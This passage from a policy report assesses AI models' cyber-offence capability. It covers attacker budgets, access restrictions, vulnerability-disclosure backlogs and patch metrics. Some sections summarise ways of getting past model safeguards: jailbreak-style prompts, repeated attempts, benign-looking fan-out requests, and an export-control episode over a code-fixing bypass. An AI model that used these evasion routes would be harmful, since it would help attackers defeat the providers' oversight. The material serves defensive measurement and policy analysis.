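It is better to test at the highest budget the developer can afford, but base the decision on a stated attacker's budget, with a margin for falling prices. The larger test also shows what the model can do on smaller budgets. In the example, a developer worried about attackers who can spend $1,000 per system would see that the model crosses the threshold at $2,300, and could tighten safeguards before prices fell by half. Google's alert thresholds could serve this purpose if the company attached budgets to them.

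The margin should be wider for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it if the estimate turns out to be too low. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards later.

### What limits on access can achieve

After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI planned to offer the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other users get a model trained to refuse such work. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

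Repeated attempts can also weaken a safeguard, since an attacker may need only one request to succeed. The 91.5% is an average over different prompts, so it doesn't measure the chance that a persistent attacker will get through. In another test, OpenAI uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI counts the model as safe only if it withstands every attack in a series, and reports how the result changes as the series gets longer. OpenAI therefore already accounts for the number of attempts when it tests its safeguards, although its Critical threshold doesn't specify one.

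Limiting access to Astra doesn't limit how often somebody runs a weaker model. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, it matched a model almost seven months older.

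If the same gap applied to Astra, open-weight models would catch up with it between January and April 2027, but that is a rough guide at best. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also gives less weight to its cyber range results because it has only a few of them.

AISI gave open and closed models the same number of attempts, so the gap may be shorter for an attacker who can make more. If a closed model has a 30% chance of completing a task in one attempt and an open-weight model has 5%, 35 attempts with the open model are about as likely to produce at least one success as five with the closed model. At AISI's prices, 35 full-length runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost less than one with Claude Opus 4.6.

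This works only if the weaker model has some chance of success. In the earlier example, even a thousand attempts left three systems uncompromised, so a model with a real chance against those three would add a threat that more attempts by the weaker model couldn't. AISI's range The Last Ones may contain such obstacles, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. On Zero Energy, a harder range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

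Whether the weaker model remains unable to do such tasks depends on why it fails. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack the cyber skill for the next step or because they can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, a scaffold that keeps track of the plan might solve it. A scaffold is less likely to make up for missing skill, though teams of small models did match Sol on some tasks outside security. Restricting the strongest model therefore probably delays attacks the most when they need skills weaker models lack, and the least when weaker models already complete them occasionally.

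### Restricting models or measuring systems

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a way of bypassing its safeguards, which was essentially to ask a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards.

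Riegler and colleagues use this episode to argue that governments should assess whole systems as well as models. The finding concerned a model with a particular prompt and task, but the restriction applied to the model alone. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores such a finding zero if a public tool can produce the same result in an equivalent scaffold within a reasonable time. This comparison would show how much danger the restricted model adds, provided the public tool gets as many attempts.

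They also argue that whoever controls a system should have to assess it. EU law does not clearly cover people who build a scaffold around another company's model. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses none. The proposed duty would apply to people who publish or rely on capability figures, since attackers would ignore it.

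Their own experiment is limited support for such a broad argument. A very small model found all nine planted flaws in a program of about 550 lines, but only with hand-built help, and the researchers had refined their pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws. Another study they cite, AgentFlow, is more persuasive. It used an automatic search for better scaffolds with an open-weight model, and found ten zero-days in a production browser, two of them critical sandbox escapes. The search ran on 192 graphics processors for a week, which would cost about $80,000 at an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour. A government could afford that, but many criminals could not. AgentFlow only found the flaws, and turning them into a complete attack would take more work.

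Supporters of access limits can reply that restricting the strongest models still holds back most attackers, because good scaffolds require expertise. Riegler and colleagues agree about the average attacker, but point out that the policy is mainly aimed at governments and organised criminals, who have the expertise. Published scaffolds also spread that expertise to others. The researchers still accept that restrictions buy time and remain necessary. The evidence supports adding tests of whole systems, but not dropping restrictions on models.

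### What providers can see

A company that hosts a model can observe use that no test before release can predict, including how much customers spend, how quickly their use grows, and sometimes whether several accounts appear to belong together. These signals matter for fan-out because each of a thousand requests may look harmless on its own. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors a wider context for those users.

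Spending alone is weak evidence of an attack. A business customer can easily spend $5,000 in a few weeks, and when a company searches its own software for flaws, its usage may look much like an attacker's. Limits on volume can also slow defenders, unless the provider knows who they are and what they are testing.

Each provider also sees only its own part of a campaign, and the developer of an open-weight model may see none of it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that host models or build services on them to secure the systems they control. Such rules could cover open-weight models that attackers rent from a hosting company, but they wouldn't let anyone monitor models that attackers run on their own hardware.

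## Measuring whether defenders can keep up

Limits on access hold attackers back for a few months, and defenders can use that time to run the same searches on their own code. After defenders find a flaw, an attacker who finds the same one can still use it until somebody has confirmed that it is real, written a fix and installed the fix on every machine that runs the software.

### From a report to an updated machine

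Suppose an agent reports the missing check in the online shop's order form. A reviewer has to decide whether the report is right, a programmer has to write and test a fix, and every shop that uses the software has to install the fix.

| Stage | Measure | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review | Confirmed share | Share of reviewed reports that prove real |
| Review | Review time | Wait between a report and a verdict |
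| Repair | Time to a fix | Wait between the maintainer's receipt of the report and the release of a fix |
| Installation | Share of systems updated | Share of machines running the fix after, say, 30 days |

The average time to fix a flaw can be misleading because it covers only flaws that have been fixed. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported an average of two weeks for severe flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them, so the average left out the other 455, however long they had been waiting. A better measure is the share of reports that maintainers fix within 90 days, calculated only for reports at least 90 days old.

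"Patched" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a patch "has landed" after the report. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Users of that version are still exposed to a flaw that looks fixed.

Organisations are often slow to install fixes that are already available. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon figures on vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which should be the most urgent to repair. Organisations fully dealt with 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in 2026, so defenders were already falling behind on installation before the latest models increased the number of fixes.

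### Project Glasswing from April to November

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave a small group of mostly large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. About 150 more organisations joined in June. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic hasn't published how many of these the partners fixed, so outsiders can track flaws from discovery to fix only for Anthropic's own search of open-source projects. The May figures below come from Help Net Security and the November ones from Anthropic.

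| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In April, maintainers had patched under 1% of what the model had found. It was too early to judge the project, since maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. They have still patched under 2% of candidates, but a candidate can be any crash or suspected flaw the model produced, and maintainers have never seen most of them. The share of reports patched is a fairer measure of maintainers' progress, and it doubled in just over five months.

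Over the 23 weeks between the two counts, the number of reports rose by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. Reports without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of those reports will turn out to be false and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch. Garrity's earlier analysis for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), put that wider count at 421. Maintainers therefore added about 208 known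 patches in the period for which VulnCheck reports 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers.

VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, but VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers, a burden of fan-out that a count of findings doesn't capture.

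### How far to trust the confirmed share

The 94.2% covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. It also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A maintainer deciding whether a report was worth reading might well exclude both.

The confirmed share can be far lower for reports that nobody has reviewed. VulnCheck describes 34 published reports that curl's developers received through OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service. The developers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, so the confirmed share was 6 of 25, or 24%. This is a small sample from one project, but it is a reason not to apply the 94.2% to everything the model finds.

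Severity ratings need a separate check, because a project that can't fix everything will start with the reports marked most serious. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In an example from Help Net Security, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server Critical, but the maintainers rated it Low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

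### Why some reports get fixed and others don't

*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares how often maintainers fixed the flaws that different programmes reported.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
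| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed Anthropic's reviewed reports five times as often as those it sent directly. Severity may explain part of the difference, because the model rated only 175 of the first 1,129 direct reports high or critical. False reports may explain more, because nobody will ever fix them. The age of the reports doesn't seem to explain it. Roughly a third of the direct reports had gone out by 22 May, compared with about a quarter of the reviewed ones, so if anything maintainers had more time to fix the direct reports.

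Review isn't enough to get most findings fixed, however. In Patch the Planet, engineers check every finding before maintainers see it (*Drishti*, 2026), but maintainers had still fixed only about a quarter. Big Sleep sent far fewer reports, and OSS-Fuzz is part of the projects' normal routine. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws, so the table can't isolate the effect of sending reports in bulk.

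Companies that scan their own code can fix it without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in code they controlled. Three large vendors studied by Lbath and colleagues also shipped many times more fixes than before, though a count of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain.

### What Cloudflare and AISI learned from their own systems

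The internet services company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's report, estimates that one agent session can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line program. Cloudflare therefore ran around 50 agents at a time on narrow questions. It also had a separate agent try to disprove each finding and checked whether an outsider could reach the flaw.

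By Anthropic's account, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team judged the false-positive rate better than human testers'. Neither company published that rate, how many hours the review took, or how long the bugs took to fix. The case shows that a large company can find many flaws this way, but not how quickly it can review and fix them.

Repair was harder to automate. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare objects that if testing a change takes a day, a two-hour target means skipping the test. It recommends designing systems so that a single flaw is of little use to an attacker. Cloudflare sells products for this purpose, but Lbath and colleagues also find better evidence for long-established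 protections than for most defences built on language models. In Android, for example, memory errors fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 as developers adopted memory-safe programming languages.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which AI agents attacked a copy of AISI's own cloud research platform. The copy contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route to other users' work for under £150 in tokens. The whole project, which used several models and methods, cost under £1,000 in tokens.

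Staff time probably cost much more. Two engineers at an assumed £500 a day would cost £10,000 over the two weeks. Asking a model to read the source code took the least setup but the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort real problems from deliberate design choices and flaws that other parts of the system already blocked. Letting agents test the running system took more preparation but gave clearer results.

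The exercise also provided some of the detection data that most tests lack. AISI's basic alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. Defenders who repeat such an exercise can record what share of attempts each system catches and how early.

### A queue of 400 flaws

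If a project receives 100 valid reports a week and fixes 60, its backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 400 after ten weeks. If it fixes them in order, the newest report will then wait almost seven weeks. After a year, the backlog will be 2,080 and the wait will be nearly 35 weeks. If the project instead began fixing 100 a week after week ten, the backlog would stay at 400. Clearing it in another ten weeks would take 140 fixes a week.

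The total number of waiting flaws can be a poor measure of how dangerous the backlog is. If 20 of every 100 reports are severe and the project fixes those first, all 400 waiting flaws will be minor, provided the severity ratings are reliable.

The remedy depends on which stage handles only 60 a week. Suppose it is review, where 100 valid reports arrive each week mixed with 150 false ones, and reviewers can read only 150 in total. They will confirm about 60 valid reports a week, and nobody will know which of the unread ones matter. Automatically filtering out 100 of the false reports would let the same reviewers read all the rest, while hiring programmers would not help.

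If repair is the slowest stage, the project's maintainers know about all 400 flaws and can rank them, but further searching only adds to the backlog. Using AI to write patches may help less than it seems. *After Cheap Discovery* argues that what takes the most effort is checking for side effects, adapting the fix to older versions and scheduling releases.

If installing fixes is the slowest step, the developer's figures will look excellent, since it has confirmed and fixed every flaw. But an organisation that can install only 60 of each week's 100 fixes will be 400 behind after ten weeks. The flaws in this backlog may be the most dangerous to leave open, because attackers can study the published fixes to find them.

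Delay can also do more harm than the simple arithmetic suggests. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models reviewers who make worse decisions when overloaded, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a growing number of attackers targeting each unpatched flaw. Both papers are theoretical, so they identify effects to measure but don't establish how large those effects are.

Anthropic names human review as the slowest stage in its open-source work. But reports reach maintainers more than six times as fast as known patches appear, so faster review would mostly move flaws from Anthropic's queue to theirs. Some maintainers have already asked the company to slow down. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, sends unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer, which leaves the review to them as well. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the scanner is for projects that already keep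 up with severe reports. A $35 million fund of credits, which TNW (2026) reported in August, is better suited to reducing the maintainers' backlog because part of it pays for patching.

### Who gains from cheaper searches?

Defenders have several advantages over attackers. A company has the source code of its own products, can search it before release, and can remove a flaw for every customer with one update. Some companies also get the strongest models months before attackers do.

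*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tested whether early access helped by comparing Glasswing companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

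The fall in the share exploited doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Doubling disclosures would halve that share even if attackers behaved exactly as before, and Mosk finds no change in the number exploited. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't cause a wave of attacks. Mosk couldn't observe whether customers installed the fixes.

Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one usable flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker's search has a 5% chance of finding each. The attacker is over 99% likely to find at least one. If defenders fix 80 of the flaws, the chance is still 64%, and if they fix 95, it is 23%. Aggarwal and Singh argue in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that software has so many flaws that fixing them one by one barely reduces the risk. Their employer, HackerOne, sells services for finding and managing vulnerabilities.

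The calculation assumes that attackers are as likely to find the flaws defenders missed as the ones defenders fixed. If both sides use similar models, defenders will tend to remove the flaws that attackers would have found, and the risk will fall faster. Lbath and colleagues provide some evidence for this, describing a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in 2026. Somebody tried to exploit that flaw before the agreed period of secrecy ended, which also shows the danger of waiting.

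Attackers can also rely on defenders to find flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes secrecy before a fix less useful. In a demonstration that Lbath and colleagues cite, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each came out. Early access to a restricted model gives little protection against such attacks if customers are slow to update.

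Public records don't yet show attackers speeding up. Lbath and colleagues found that, among vulnerabilities the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Their 2026 figure covers only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, so it can't show whether attackers sped up in the autumn.

The gains are also uneven. According to Mosk, after Glasswing began, independent researchers who had specialised in the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other software. This may help other vendors, but it also gives them more reports to handle. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. A small hospital could therefore become less safe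 even while the large company that makes its software becomes safer.

### Measurements that would show the balance moving

A rise in the number of flaws found is compatible with either side gaining. Other figures would distinguish between the two:

- The number of flaws attackers exploit, alongside the share. Only a fall in the number, with similar monitoring, would suggest that defenders are taking usable flaws away.
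- The share of exploited flaws that defenders had already found. A high share would mean that review, repair or installation is failing. A low one would mean that attackers are still finding flaws that defenders miss.
- The share of severe reports fixed within 90 days, and the age of those still open. If both improve while reports keep rising, repair is keeping up.
- The time from a fix to the first attack, compared with the time until 90% of systems have the fix. In one study cited by Lbath and colleagues, automatic updates took 27 days to reach just half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. An attacker who needs only a few days would find most of them still exposed.
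- The number of new severe flaws from a repeated search with the same model, scaffold and budget. A steady fall after repairs would suggest that the supply within that system's reach is running out. A stronger model should then search the same code.
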